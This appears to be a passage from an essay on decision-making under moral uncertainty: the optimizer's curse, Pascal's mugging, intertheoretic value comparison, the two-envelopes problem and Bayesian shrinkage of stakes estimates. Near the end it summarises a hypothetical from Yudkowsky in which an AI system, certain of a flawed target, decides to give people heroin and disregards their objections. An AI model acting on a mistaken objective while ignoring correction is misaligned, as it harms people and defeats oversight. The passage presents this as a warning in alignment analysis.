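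Surveys suggest that people can make very large errors about small probabilities. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* introduced the results of a 2022 forecasting tournament. For comparison, the institute also surveyed 912 college graduates, whose median estimate of the chance of human extinction by 2100 was 5%. In a follow-up, it gave respondents examples of rare events, such as the 1-in-300,000 lifetime chance of dying from lightning, and asked them to answer in the form "1 in X". The median was now 1 in 15 million, 750,000 times lower. Whatever the true probability, at least one of these medians is wrong by a factor of more than 800. In 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, Karger, who worked on the tournament, says "we don't know how to elicit forecasts in low-probability domains".

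Very small probabilities are also sensitive to mistakes in the reasoning behind them. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, consider a report that puts the probability of a catastrophe at one in a billion. That figure holds only if the report's argument is sound. With X for the catastrophe and A for the argument being sound, the overall probability is

P(X) = P(X | A) P(A) + P(X | not A) P(not A).

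Suppose the argument has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being flawed, and the catastrophe has a one-in-a-thousand chance of happening if the argument is flawed. The overall probability is then just over one in a million, a thousand times the report's figure. Ord and colleagues think a one-in-a-thousand chance of a flaw is rather optimistic. They cite an estimate that between 0.1% and 1% of papers in a large biomedical database would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the top ones. The same chance of a flaw would make almost no difference to an estimated probability of 10%.

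A small chance that an argument is flawed can raise a very low probability estimate a thousandfold, but it lowers a very high stakes estimate only slightly. For example, suppose an argument implies a stake of 10,000, but the stake is really 1 if the argument is flawed. A 10% chance of a flaw then lowers the average stake only to about 9,000.

### Planning for one's own mistakes

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy warns that small credences in theories with extreme stakes can "hijack our deliberations". The standard example is Pascal's mugging, in which a stranger promises you an enormous reward in exchange for your wallet. An agent that maximizes expected value should hand over its wallet if the reward is large enough, however unlikely the stranger is to be honest. Yudkowsky's original post, *Pascal's Mugging*, observes that tiny differences between tiny probabilities would then dominate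 an AI system's choice.

*Notes on Pascal's Mugging* develops one response, which is to lower the credence in proportion to the claimed reward. *Planning for Pascal's Mugging* (Russell 2022) explores a different one through a dialogue between Pascal and his friend Arnauld. Pascal expects to meet more muggers, and Arnauld asks him to plan for the mistakes he is likely to make about their honesty.

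In their first example, there are two equally common types of mugger. Given how they look, muggers of one type have a 10⁻¹⁶ chance of being honest, and muggers of the other have a 10⁻²⁰ chance. Pascal can't tell them apart, and his guesses are no better than chance. Whichever type he guesses, the average probability that the mugger is honest is

½ × 10⁻¹⁶ + ½ × 10⁻²⁰ ≈ 5 × 10⁻¹⁷.

The wallet is worth 1 unit of utility. Each mugger asks Pascal for his estimate and then offers a reward just large enough to make the deal look 50% profitable:

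| Pascal's estimate | Reward offered | Apparent value | Average value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻¹⁶ | 1.5 × 10¹⁶ | 1.5 | 0.75 |
| 10⁻²⁰ | 1.5 × 10²⁰ | 1.5 | 7,500 |

The two offers will look equally good to Pascal when he gets them, but he should plan to refuse after a high estimate and accept after a low one. This means trading only with the muggers he trusts least. Pascal calls this bizarre, and Arnauld explains that a surprisingly low estimate is more likely to be too low than too high.

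In this example, planning for mistakes halves the high estimate and multiplies the low one by about 5,000, so it isn't a general discount on long shots. It also doesn't protect Pascal from generous muggers. The mugger he met before the dialogue begins made an offer with an apparent value of 100 times that of the wallet, and halving that still leaves 50 times. Larger discounts require a stronger tendency to overestimate, which Russell models with errors on a log-odds scale. Even then, some finite reward is always large enough to justify paying.

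Pascal objects that if his guesses are worthless, he should ignore them and keep the average of 5 × 10⁻¹⁷ in every case. Arnauld accepts this for the simple example. But a real person has some ability to judge honesty and so ought to adjust the probability somewhat. Because the size of that adjustment is also an estimate, it may be too large or too small.

Near the end, Arnauld asks, "How confident are you really about your utilities?" The same arithmetic applies to utilities. If a stake is equally likely to be 1 or 10,000 and the agent's estimates are no better than chance, the agent should use about 5,000 whether its estimate is 1 or 10,000.

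A mugger compensates for a low probability by offering more, so Pascal still faces a tempting offer when he underestimates the probability. Nothing compensates when an agent underestimates the stakes of a hypothesis in the mixture. The hypothesis then has little influence, and the agent may never examine it again. A correction therefore has to raise the low estimates for neglected hypotheses as well as lower the estimate for the leading one.

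### When errors in credence and stake go together

So far, errors in credence have had no connection with errors in stakes. If the two are correlated, with correlation ρ, the error in the log weight has variance

σₚ² + σₛ² + 2ρσₚσₛ,

where σₚ and σₛ are the standard deviations of the two log errors. Suppose ten hypotheses deserve equal weight, and their credences are small enough that the ceiling and the required sum don't matter. If the errors are normally distributed on the log scale and both standard deviations are one order of magnitude, the correlation has the following effects:

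| Correlation | Chance that a given weight is at least 100 times too high | Median overestimate of the largest weight |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0% | none |
| −0.5 | 2% | 32-fold |
| 0 | 8% | 130-fold |
| 0.5 | 12% | 390-fold |
| 1 | 16% | 1,000-fold |

Errors in probability and scale become positively correlated when the agent bases both estimates on the same argument. Suppose an animal reacts violently to injury. The agent may treat the reaction as evidence that the animal feels pain and that the pain is intense. If the reaction is only a reflex, both estimates are too high.

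Suppose a single argument supports a credence of 0.2 and a stake of 1,000, but the right figures are 0.002 and 10 if the argument is flawed. An agent that wrongly accepts it overestimates each figure a hundredfold, and their product, the weight, ten-thousandfold. If the argument has a 10% chance of being flawed, the weight has a 10% chance of being overestimated by that much. If the credence and the stake rested on separate, independent arguments, each with a 10% chance of being flawed, both arguments would fail only 1% of the time.

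A 10% chance that the argument is flawed lowers the weight only from 200 to about 180, which is the average of 200 if the argument is sound and 0.02 if it isn't. The agent has to average the weights. Averaging the credence and the stake separately and then multiplying gives about 162, because this ignores that the high figures occur together. But the failure rate may be much higher than 10%. An argument that raises both the credence and the stake is especially likely to put its hypothesis in the lead, whether or not it is sound, so the arguments behind leading hypotheses may fail more often than arguments in general. If 90% of them were flawed, the average weight would be about 20.

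A second argument helps most when it doesn't depend on the first, because a mistaken premise shared by both would undermine both. Ord and colleagues point out that independent arguments for the same conclusion reduce the remaining doubt. If two such arguments each have a one-in-a-thousand chance of being flawed, the chance that both are flawed is one in a million.

People may also raise a probability because the outcome is serious. In *Severity influences categorical likelihood communications*, Liefgreen, Jenkins and colleagues (2024) ran two studies with a total of 363 weather professionals in Southeast Asia. Participants saw the numerical probability of an impact and issued a warning by choosing a cell on a grid, with rows for likelihood and columns for severity. They tended to choose a higher likelihood for severe impacts than for minor ones with the same stated probability, even though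 they could express severity through the column.

In the main study, the effect was statistically significant in Indonesia and Vietnam but not in Malaysia or the Philippines, while the pilot had found it in the Philippines and not in Indonesia. In all four countries, participants who classified an impact as more severe also tended to classify it as more likely. Liefgreen and colleagues suggest that forecasters may exaggerate because underestimating a severe risk has worse consequences than overestimating it. The warnings may therefore differ from what the forecasters believed. Whatever the reason, anyone who multiplies likelihood by severity still counts severity twice.

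*Unrealistic comparative optimism* describes an experiment that shows the same pattern. Participants saw a grid representing a farmer's apples and judged how likely his daughter was to pick a bad one at random. Their estimates were higher when the bad apples were "fatally poisonous" than when they were "sour".

Probability and stakes can also move in opposite directions. Thorstad's *High risk, low reward* examines the value of reducing the risk of human extinction. In its simplest model, each century has the same value v and the same extinction risk r. Surviving the current century is worth v/r, counting that century and the expected future after it. A policy that cuts this century's risk by a fraction f lowers the chance of extinction by fr, so it is worth

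fr × v/r = fv.

If every century has the same value and the same extinction risk r, an analyst who overestimates r tenfold, and uses that r for both factors, overestimates the chance of extinction this century tenfold and underestimates what extinction would destroy tenfold, so the errors cancel. These are empirical probabilities rather than credences in value hypotheses, but the errors multiply in the same way. Under other assumptions, the underestimate can outweigh the overestimate. If the value of each century grows with the square of its number, starting at v for this century, cutting this century's risk by 10% is worth 4.5v when r is 20% and 49,950v when r is 0.2%.

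The errors cancel in the simple model only if the analyst uses the same risk estimate throughout. An analyst might take a 20% risk from a pessimistic source but value survival at 1,000 centuries, which assumes a 0.1% risk. They would then value a 10% cut in risk at 0.02 × 1,000v, or 20v, which is 200 times the model's answer of 0.1v. The two risk figures could be consistent if risk is high now and will soon fall to a very low level, but Thorstad argues that this hypothesis is poorly supported.

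## Whether a value hypothesis has a true stake

The overestimates described so far exceeded a correct figure, such as the amount of oil in a field or the true probability of one of titotal's simulated threats. A stake, however, may have no correct figure. If someone multiplies every utility under a hypothesis by 1,000, the hypothesis still ranks all actions, and all gambles between them, as before. If a hypothesis is only a ranking, stakes of 1 and 1,000 describe the same view, and neither is too high.

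### Empirical quantities and exchange rates

This doubt applies to only part of a stake. Write the stake as a product, sᵢ = kᵢnᵢ. The empirical part nᵢ is the amount that depends on the choice, in the hypothesis's own unit, such as a number of lives or hours of pain. The exchange rate kᵢ converts that unit into the one that all the hypotheses share. If the agent has the right exchange rate but only an estimate n̂ᵢ of the empirical part, then

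ŝᵢ / sᵢ = kᵢn̂ᵢ / kᵢnᵢ = n̂ᵢ / nᵢ.

The exchange rate kᵢ cancels in the ratio of the estimated stake to the true one. An agent that counts ten times too many lives therefore overestimates the stake tenfold on any view that gives kᵢ a definite value, whether that value comes from a moral fact, a convention or an engineer's decision.

*Moral Uncertainty* gives an example in which the exchange rate between two theories is easy to settle and most of the difficulty is empirical. Prior-existence utilitarianism counts only the welfare of people who already exist, while total utilitarianism also counts everyone who will ever live. It is natural to assume that a present person matters equally under both. The book puts the number of present people at 7 billion and the expected number of future people at 10 to 20 trillion, assuming a one-in-ten chance that humanity lasts as long as a typical mammalian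 species. The stake in human survival is then about 1,400 to 2,900 times as large under total utilitarianism. If the chance were really one in a thousand, the ratio would be only about 15 to 30, and the agent would have overestimated the stake roughly a hundredfold without making any moral mistake.

### Stakes as moral facts

Some exchange rates seem obvious. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord compare two utilitarian hypotheses that agree about human welfare, but only one of them counts animals. In their example, 100 humans and 800 animals are at stake, and an animal is worth half as much as a human if it counts. If a human is worth the same under both hypotheses, the stakes are 100 and 500. Giving both hypotheses a stake of 100 would imply that humans matter only a fifth as much if animals matter too, which nobody has a reason to believe.

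They also argue that two hypotheses can rank every option alike and still differ in their stakes. Sophie at first thinks that everyone's welfare matters, but that the welfare of her family and friends matters more because of her relationships with them. Later she decides that everyone matters equally. She might have concluded that relationships add nothing, so her family matters less than she had thought, or that she should regard everyone as family, so strangers matter more than she had thought. Either way, she should maximize total welfare. But the stakes are higher if everyone is family, so that version should influence her more if she also gives some credence to a rival theory.

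MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord explain what such a difference consists in by analogy with the metaphysics of mass. It seems that everything in the universe could have been twice as massive, with all the ratios between masses unchanged. This makes sense if each object's mass is a property of that object and not just a relation to other objects. They suggest that options likewise have definite amounts of choiceworthiness. A hypothesis's true stake is then the difference between the amounts that the best and worst options would have if the hypothesis were true. An agent can overestimate that difference like any other quantity, so the optimizer's curse applies in full.

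This account defines a true stake but doesn't provide a way to measure one. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord treat each rescaled version of a theory as a separate theory and have the agent divide its credence among the versions, using intuition and argument. For example, they find it implausible that a year of healthy life for a typical person in a rich country matters a million times as much as utilitarians think. Errors in the exchange rate then become errors in credence, but even a little misplaced credence in a version with enormous stakes can greatly inflate the average.

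*Rationality and Moral Risk* (Tarsney 2017) bases comparisons between theories on their content, including their explanations of why things have value. Suppose one theory values pleasure and beauty, and another values beauty and knowledge. Unless something explains a difference, the reasons to promote beauty should be equally strong under both, so beauty can serve as the shared unit.

MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord test this idea on an agent who divides her credence among three theories:

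| Theory | What it values | Rate of exchange within the theory |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Pleasure and knowledge | 1 unit of pleasure = 1 of knowledge |
| 2 | Knowledge and beauty | 1 unit of knowledge = 1 of beauty |
| 3 | Beauty and pleasure | 1 unit of beauty = 2 of pleasure |

If knowledge is worth the same under theories 1 and 2, and beauty is worth the same under theories 2 and 3, then pleasure must be worth twice as much under theory 1 as under theory 3, so it can't also be worth the same under both. Tarsney answers that the agent needs some belief that explains the difference and is irrational without one. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord reply that this assumes the agent must have beliefs about how theories compare, which a skeptic denies.

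The two routes around the loop give values for the stake that differ by only a factor of two. An estimate that is 10,000 times too high by one route is still 5,000 times too high by the other. So an estimate can be clearly too high even when the true stake is only roughly defined.

### Doubts about intertheoretic comparison

Skeptics point out that a hypothesis's ranking of gambles determines the ratios between utility differences but not the size of the unit. For example, if option B is exactly as good as a 50–50 gamble between A and C, then B's utility lies halfway between theirs. But if uᵢ represents the ranking, so does auᵢ + b for any positive a and any b. Makins (2025), in *Suppositional Desires and Rational Choice Under Moral Uncertainty*, calls this the Scale Problem. He separates it from the Reference Problem, which is that some theories have such different conceptions of value that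 converting between them may not make sense.

Gustafsson (2022), in *Second Thoughts About My Favourite Theory*, grants that comparing value across moral theories doesn't require a universal scale, just as national currencies can have exchange rates without an international currency. But he doubts that moral theories have any non-arbitrary exchange rates. Markets set the rates for currencies, but moral theories typically include no claims about how their values compare with those of other theories.

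Total and average utilitarianism show how much can depend on the rate. In an example by the philosopher Brian Hedden, which MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord quote, an agent can raise the population from 6 billion to 24 billion by halving average happiness. Total happiness would double and average happiness would fall. The agent should reject the change only if its credence in average utilitarianism is high enough:

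| Units of total happiness that count as much as one unit of average happiness | Credence in average utilitarianism needed to reject the change |
|---|---|
| 1 | 99.9999999917% |
| 6 billion | 67% |
| 24 billion | 33% |

At a rate of 6 billion, the two theories assign the same value to making everyone in the original population slightly happier. For the larger population, the rate that does this is 24 billion. Gustafsson considers the one-to-one rate implausible because average utilitarianism would then have almost no weight, and he finds every other rate arbitrary and even less plausible.

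Côté (2023), in *There Is No Such Thing as Expected Moral Choice-Worthiness*, proves that expected choiceworthiness is undefined under very minimal definitions of a moral theory. His results also imply that every theory of decision-making under moral uncertainty "must generate pathological results", so they don't favor any alternative to expected choiceworthiness.

If these skeptics are right, the firefighting robot's deontological stake of 9,000 is arbitrary, not overestimated. No lower figure would be more accurate, and further study could not improve the choice, but the choice still determines which room the robot enters. Once the robot has picked an exchange rate, it can still be wrong about how many people are in the building. The optimizer's curse would then apply to the empirical parts of the stakes but not to the exchange rates.

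Ignoring stakes altogether also causes problems, as Gustafsson shows in criticizing My Favourite Theory, a rule he and Olle Torpman had earlier defended. An agent using this rule follows whichever theory it finds most credible. Suppose an agent has 50% credence in each of two theories and expects news that will raise its credence in one of them to 60%. It will then choose between a risky option, worth 5 under the theory that the news supports and 1 under the other, and a safe option, worth 4 under both. Under the rule, it will always choose the risky option. But whichever theory is true, the news has a 60% chance of supporting it, so the risky option is worth 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 1 = 3.4 on average. By the standards of both theories, the agent would do better to choose the safe option. The calculation compares values only within each theory, so a skeptic about comparing stakes across theories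 can't dismiss it. Gustafsson extends the argument to some voting and normalization rules that also avoid comparing stakes.

MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord reply to skeptics that a few hard cases don't show that comparisons are always impossible, and that the argument from arbitrary units proves too much, since it would also rule out the obvious comparisons. They accept that some theories may be incomparable. For example, if someone is certain that pleasure and achievement would be incomparable if both had value, she can reasonably think that a theory valuing only pleasure is incomparable with one valuing only achievement. An agent may therefore have some hypotheses with a true relative stake and others without one.

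### Scales set by agents and designers

The scale could also come from the agent. Makins would ask how much the agent desires an option, supposing that a theory is true, rather than how much value the theory assigns to the option. All the answers describe one agent's desires, so they can share a scale even if the theories don't.

His example is a lottery winner with 40% credence in an impartial theory and 60% credence in a theory that gives special weight to family. The impartial theory favors donating to a malaria charity by 990 units, and the family theory favors giving to relatives by 20. The charity gets the money, because 0.4 × 990 = 396 and 0.6 × 20 is only 12. But suppose that when the winner imagines the impartial theory is true, they would prefer the charity by only 25 units on the scale of their own desires, while the other gap stays at 20. Then the relatives get the money, because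 0.4 × 25 = 10, which is less than 12. The winner can still be wrong about the stakes, since people may misjudge what they would want if they came to accept a theory they now doubt.

MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord object to a related proposal, which measures stakes by how strongly the agent would be disposed to blame someone. If a theory's truth would depress the agent, the agent might be less disposed to do anything, including blame someone, but the theory's stakes would be no lower. The same objection applies to measuring stakes by desires if stakes are moral facts. It has less force against Makins, who asks what is rational for an agent given its own ends.

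People could also adopt a convention, much as a metal cylinder in France once defined the kilogram. The philosopher Andrew Sepielli has suggested that the difference between two precisely described options, such as listening to music and killing for fun, might define one unit of choiceworthiness. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord reject this as an explanation of moral facts, because egoists and utilitarians disagree about how large that difference is. But a convention can settle what counts as an error without being neutral. Suppose an AI system's designers decide that a broken promise matters as much as ten minutes of pain, and the system treats it as equal to 1,000 minutes. The system has overestimated the exchange rate a hundredfold relative to their decision, even if they could just as reasonably have chosen five minutes or twenty.

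### The two-envelopes problem

An agent that is unsure of an exchange rate can't always take an average. A similar difficulty arises in a well-known puzzle in which one envelope contains twice as much money as another, and you hold one without knowing which. Swapping gains you nothing on average. If the envelopes contain $10 and $20, you gain $10 by swapping when you hold the $10 and lose $10 when you hold the $20. But if you call the amount in your envelope x, the other seems equally likely to contain 2x or x/2, which average 1.25x, so it seems you should swap. By the same reasoning, you should then swap back. The mistake is to average the two cases as if x were the same amount in both, when it is $10 in one and $20 in the other.

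Now suppose an agent has equal credence in two hypotheses and thinks the ratio s₁/s₂ is equally likely to be 10 or 1/10. The average stakes depend on the unit:

| Unit | Average stake of hypothesis 1 | Average stake of hypothesis 2 | Larger weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| The stake of hypothesis 2 | 5.05 | 1 | Hypothesis 1 |
| The stake of hypothesis 1 | 1 | 5.05 | Hypothesis 2 |
| Whichever stake is smaller | 5.5 | 5.5 | Neither |

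Using s₂ as the unit amounts to assuming that s₂ is fixed and only s₁ varies. The odds on the ratio don't show whether that is true. The choice of unit matters more when the ratio is more uncertain. If the ratio varies around 1 as widely as the log-symmetric errors with σ = 2 did, the agent could favor either hypothesis by a factor of about 40,000 just by choosing the unit.

The problem can arise even when both quantities are ordinary facts. Shiller (2024), in *The Moral Two Envelopes Problem and the Moral Weights*, imagines learning from an infallible source that donations to a tuberculosis charity and a lead-removal charity have relative values of either 10:1 or 1:2, with equal probability. If you hold your estimate for the lead charity fixed, the tuberculosis charity is worth 5.25 times as much on average. If you instead hold your estimate for the tuberculosis charity fixed, the lead charity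 is worth 1.05 times as much on average. You need to know which of your earlier estimates was wrong, and you can't learn that from the ratio.

### Moral weights

Much of the discussion concerns moral weights, which express how much the welfare of different animals matters. In Reducing Suffering's *Two Envelopes Problem for Brain Size and Moral Uncertainty*, Brian Tomasik considers whether to spare one human or two elephants from pain. He assumes, for illustration, that an elephant has a quarter as many neurons as a human, and that there is a 50% chance that all animals count equally and a 50% chance that they count in proportion to their neurons. Helping the elephants is then either twice or half as good as helping the human, so it is 1.25 times as good on average. By the same reasoning, helping the human is on average 1.25 times as good as helping the elephants.

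Tomasik thinks the problem has a solution if the uncertainty is factual. Suppose pleasure consists in a certain kind of neural firing, which scientists have measured in humans but not in elephants. The value of helping the human is then known to be 1, and the average value of helping the elephants is 1.25. If the uncertainty is about how much different brains ought to count, he sees no solution, because the two theories have different utility functions and one can multiply either function by any positive number. Multiplying the neuron-count theory's values by 1,000 gives an average of 500.5 for helping the human and 251 for helping the elephants.

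The choice of unit can change whether a life seems worth living. In another of Tomasik's examples, Jim has a mostly happy life and then dies of a painful cancer at 23. On one view his happiness outweighs his suffering ten to one, and on another his suffering outweighs his happiness ten to one. If we give the two views equal credence and set the value of his happiness at 10 under both, his life has an average value of −40.5. The average becomes +4.05 if we instead set the value of his suffering at −1 under both. Tomasik prefers to divide resources between the views by bargaining instead of averaging their values.

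Shiller argues that the problem doesn't affect the Moral Weights Project, in which the research organization Rethink Priorities averaged estimates of animals' capacity for welfare. The project assumes that only pleasure and pain matter. Its theories disagree about a factual question, namely which features of brains and behavior indicate pleasure and pain. Under every theory, a human has a weight of 1 and not existing as a subject of welfare has a weight of 0. Shiller defends fixing the human weight on the grounds that people know from experience how much a pricked finger hurts, and learning how human suffering compares with that of chickens wouldn't change how much it hurts. Any new information about the ratio should therefore change the estimate for chickens.

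Some commenters on Shiller's post objected that aliens could reason in the same way. Suppose welfare is proportional to neuron count, and a human thinks an alien has a 50% chance of having as many neurons as a human, a 25% chance of having ten times as many and a 25% chance of having a tenth as many. The alien then counts for 3.025 humans on average. An alien with matching beliefs about humans would conclude that a human counts for 3.025 aliens. Defenders of the project replied that the human and the alien each have evidence from experience that the other lacks, so the two could reasonably disagree.

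A more formal reply was that the odds on the ratio must usually depend on what human experience turns out to be like. If either human or alien welfare is worth N and the other is worth N/2, then learning that human welfare is worth N shows that alien welfare is worth N/2. An agent with probabilities for the sizes of both stakes in a common unit, and not just for their ratio, can calculate both averages without paradox. One critic agreed but had never seen anyone attempt this for animals. It would mean asking how good or bad conscious experience might have been and comparing one's own experience with the answer. The critic doubted that this makes sense, because moral views may have no common unit in which to state such probabilities.

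Shiller thinks a fixed point can also work across moral theories that value something for the same reasons. His example is hedonism and a variant that also values autonomy. Pleasure is valuable for the same reasons in both, so a unit of pleasure can serve as the common measure, as beauty did in the illustration of Tarsney's approach. A common measure is harder to find for the firefighting robot, because its utilitarian and deontological theories give different reasons for saving a person.

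### True values, the formal target and the current estimate

An AI system can have a wrong stake for two reasons, which the Arbital page on Goodhart's Curse helps to separate. Yudkowsky uses V for people's true values, T for the formal target that designers give the system in the hope that it matches V, and U for the system's current estimate of T. Write s(V), s(T) and s(U) for the stake of one hypothesis under each. The total error is then a product:

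s(U) / s(V) = [s(U) / s(T)] × [s(T) / s(V)].

As the system learns, s(U) approaches s(T) and the first factor approaches 1. Learning doesn't change the second factor, because T defines the learning target.

For example, suppose that the designers make a mistake with units and write an exchange rate into T that is 100 times what they intended. The system also starts out thinking that the hypothesis concerns 50 times fewer beings than it really does:

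| | Error of U relative to T | Error of T relative to V | Error of U relative to V |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before learning | 1/50 | 100 | 2 |
| After learning | 1 | 100 | 100 |

The system now estimates T perfectly, but its estimate has risen from twice V to a hundred times V, because its ignorance about the number of beings had offset most of the designers' mistake.

Yudkowsky describes a similar reversal. Designers define T in terms of human brains, and the young system knows little about brains, so it treats people's objections as evidence about T. Later it scans a brain and works out that, under T as written, it should give people heroin. It is now certain about T, so it no longer learns anything from people shouting "stop!" T was wrong from the start, but the system's earlier uncertainty had kept it from acting on the error.

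What counts as an error in T depends on what determines the exchange rates. If they are moral facts, T can be wrong even when it exactly matches the designers' intentions. If the designers' intentions determine them, T is wrong only where it departs from those intentions. If nothing determines them, the designers must still choose rates or use a rule that doesn't need them, and no evidence about people's values will show that they chose badly.

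Designers could leave the exchange rate out of T and define it as, say, the rate they would endorse on reflection. Their objections would then be evidence about the rate. Yudkowsky warns that the system's search would also exploit any mistake in such a definition. Designers also can't keep the system cautious by making its uncertainty permanent. If no observation could settle the exchange rate, the system could learn nothing about it from people's objections. A system cautious enough to allow for every possible rate might never act, and its programmers would be tempted to switch the caution off in cases that looked safe.

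## Shrinking stakes estimates toward a prior

If a stake has a true value, whatever determines that value, the agent can treat its stakes estimate as a measurement and use Bayes' rule to combine it with a prior, the agent's probability distribution for the stake before it sees the estimate. The result is a posterior distribution, whose average is the posterior mean. Smith and Winkler recommend choosing by posterior means. Replacing each estimate with its posterior mean usually moves it toward the prior, and moves noisier estimates further. Statisticians call this shrinkage.

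### Why the agent needs the mean

The mixture multiplies each stake by numbers the agent already has and adds up the results. Its average therefore depends on each stake only through that stake's average. If D stands for everything the agent has seen, then

E[Σᵢ pᵢ sᵢ uᵢ(a) | D] = Σᵢ pᵢ E[sᵢ | D] uᵢ(a),

so the agent can replace each ŝᵢ with the posterior mean E[sᵢ | D] and maximize as before. (The average is over what the stake might be if hypothesis i is true. If the same evidence bears on the credence and the stake, the agent has to average their product, as in the earlier example of a single argument supporting both.)

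Once the estimates have been shrunk, they need no further penalty for uncertainty. Two hypotheses with the same credence and the same posterior mean deserve the same weight, even if the agent knows one stake to within 1% and the other only to within a factor of ten. The agent should use the posterior mean rather than the median, because the median can leave out most of a stake's expected value. A stake with a 60% chance of being 1 and a 40% chance of being 1,000 has a median of 1 but a mean of about 400.

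Posterior means also lead to better choices. *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* (2019), a blog post on Smith and Winkler's article, gives a short proof. Let k be the option with the highest posterior mean and j the option with the highest raw estimate. Given the data, each option's expected true value is its posterior mean, so k is at least as good as j on average. It is strictly better unless the two methods always make equally good choices.

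The proof that posterior means avoid the optimizer's curse assumes that the true values really come from the prior. This explains how the result can hold under a very flat prior, even though posterior means are then almost the same as raw estimates, which the curse does affect. If true values were as spread out as such a prior implies, errors would rarely change which option ranked first, and the curse would be negligible even for raw estimates. An agent that adopts a flat prior only because it is ignorant doesn't get this protection.

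### Normal errors

In Smith and Winkler's basic model, the true stake has a normal prior with mean m and variance τ², and the estimate adds an independent normal error with variance σ². The posterior mean is a weighted average,

E[s | ŝ] = Bŝ + (1 − B)m, where B = τ² / (τ² + σ²).

B is the share of the variance in the estimates that comes from real differences between stakes. In the earlier pool, the true stakes had a mean of 10, and the true stakes and the estimation errors each had a standard deviation of 2. B is therefore 0.5, so stakes estimated at 14 averaged only 12.

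The noise matters only relative to the prior spread. In titotal's simulation of charitable interventions, where the true effects averaged zero, B is 0.8 for the ordinary interventions and 0.2 for the speculative ones, whose errors were four times as large. A speculative intervention therefore needs an estimate four times as high to be equal after shrinking. If the true effects of speculative interventions had also varied four times as much, both groups would have had a B of 0.8.

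Review sites use the same formula. GiveWell's *Why we can't take expected value estimates literally (even when they're unbiased)* (2011), by the charity evaluator's co-founder Holden Karnofsky, describes how BeerAdvocate ranked beers. The site in effect gave every beer ten extra reviews at 3.66 stars, the site-wide average. A beer with three five-star reviews would score 3.97, while one with 200 reviews averaging 4.75 would score 4.70.

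Karnofsky notes that the site gave no formal justification for the number ten. In principle, the normal model can be used to choose the number. If individual reviews of a beer have variance ω², the average of v reviews has error variance ω²/v, and B becomes v/(v + ω²/τ²). The right number of extra reviews is therefore ω²/τ², the ratio of the variance among reviews of one beer to the variance in true quality among beers. Karnofsky believed that BeerAdvocate had once used a larger number, and that its rankings changed dramatically when the site lowered it.

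### Multiplicative errors

When errors are multiplicative, a normal distribution suits the logarithm of the stake better than the stake itself. Suppose that ln s is normal with mean μ and variance τ², and that ln ŝ equals ln s plus an independent normal error with mean 0 and variance σ². With B defined as before, the posterior distribution of ln s is normal with mean μ + B(ln ŝ − μ) and variance Bσ². The average of a log-normal quantity exceeds its median by a factor of e to the power of half its log variance, so

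E[s | ŝ] = exp(μ + B(ln ŝ − μ) + Bσ²/2).

An agent that shrinks the logarithm and converts it back leaves out the last term and gets the posterior median.

The formula has a simpler form. From the definition of B, Bσ² equals (1 − B)τ², so the exponent is B ln ŝ + (1 − B)(μ + τ²/2). The prior mean of the stake is m = exp(μ + τ²/2). Therefore

E[s | ŝ] = ŝᴮ m¹⁻ᴮ,

a weighted geometric average of the estimate and the prior mean. Dividing by ŝ leaves a correction factor of (m/ŝ)¹⁻ᴮ, which is below 1 exactly when the estimate exceeds the prior mean.

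The threshold is the prior mean, not the prior median, and the two can be far apart. If the median is 1 and the standard deviation is one order of magnitude, the mean is about 14. An estimate of 10 should go up, even though it is ten times the median, because it is below the mean. As the noise increases, the posterior mean approaches 14, not zero.

The formula assumes that an estimate is equally likely to be too high or too low. If the agent has already divided its estimates by a constant to make them right on average, it must undo that step before applying the formula. It also should not apply the full formula to a figure that an analyst has already partly corrected by discounting it for weak evidence, because that would count the same doubt twice.

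*Updating Toward the Signal* shows that a posterior mean lies between the prior mean and the estimate if the prior and the error are both symmetric and single-peaked, but that without restrictions any combination of the three numbers can occur. Suppose a stake is either 1 or 100, with equal probability, and an estimate with a standard error of 0.3 orders of magnitude comes out at 20. The estimate is off by a factor of 5 if the stake is 100 and by a factor of 20 if it is 1, so the stake is almost certainly 100. The posterior mean is 99.9, well above both the estimate and the prior mean of 50.5.

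The log-normal formula can change the firefighting robot's decision. Suppose the utilitarian stake is fixed at 1, and the prior for the deontological stake has a median of 1 and a spread of one order of magnitude. If the estimate of 9,000 has an error of one order of magnitude, the posterior mean is about 357. The deontological weight is then 3.6, against 0.99 for the utilitarian weight, and the robot still goes right. If the error is two orders, the posterior mean is about 51 and the deontological weight is about 0.5, so the robot goes left. The decision changes when the error reaches about 1.5 orders.

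### Two comparisons between hypotheses

When all the stakes have the same prior and equally noisy estimates, the factor m¹⁻ᴮ is common to every hypothesis. The weights are then proportional to pᵢŝᵢᴮ. If B is 0.5, shrinkage replaces each stakes estimate with its square root, up to that common factor:

| | Likelier hypothesis | Less likely hypothesis |
|---|---|---|
| Credence | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Stakes estimate | 50 | 1,000 |
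| Raw weight | 45 | 100 |
| Credence × √(stakes estimate) | 6.4 | 3.2 |

Shrinking the estimates reduces the less likely hypothesis from more than twice its rival's weight to half. Its stakes estimate is 20 times its rival's and its credence is a ninth of its rival's, so it has the greater weight only if 20ᴮ exceeds 9, which requires B > 0.73. The order reverses when the spread of the errors is more than about 60% of the spread of the prior.

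The common factor still matters if the agent compares the mixture with something outside it. If the prior median is 1 and the prior and the errors both have a spread of one order of magnitude, the posterior means are 27 and 119. Leaving out the common factor would give 7.1 and 32.

When one stakes estimate is much noisier than another, how they compare depends on the spread of the prior. Suppose two hypotheses have equal credence, and each stake has a prior median of 1. The grounded hypothesis has a stakes estimate of 10 with an error of half an order of magnitude. The speculative one has an estimate of 1,000 with an error of two orders of magnitude.

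| Prior spread | Grounded: posterior median | Grounded: posterior mean | Speculative: posterior median | Speculative: posterior mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 order | 6.3 | 10.7 | 4.0 | 33 |
| 0.5 orders | 3.2 | 4.4 | 1.5 | 2.8 |

With the wider prior, shrinkage cuts the speculative hypothesis's lead from a hundredfold to threefold. With the narrower prior, the grounded hypothesis has the larger stakes estimate. The ranking changes at a prior spread of about 0.72 orders of magnitude.

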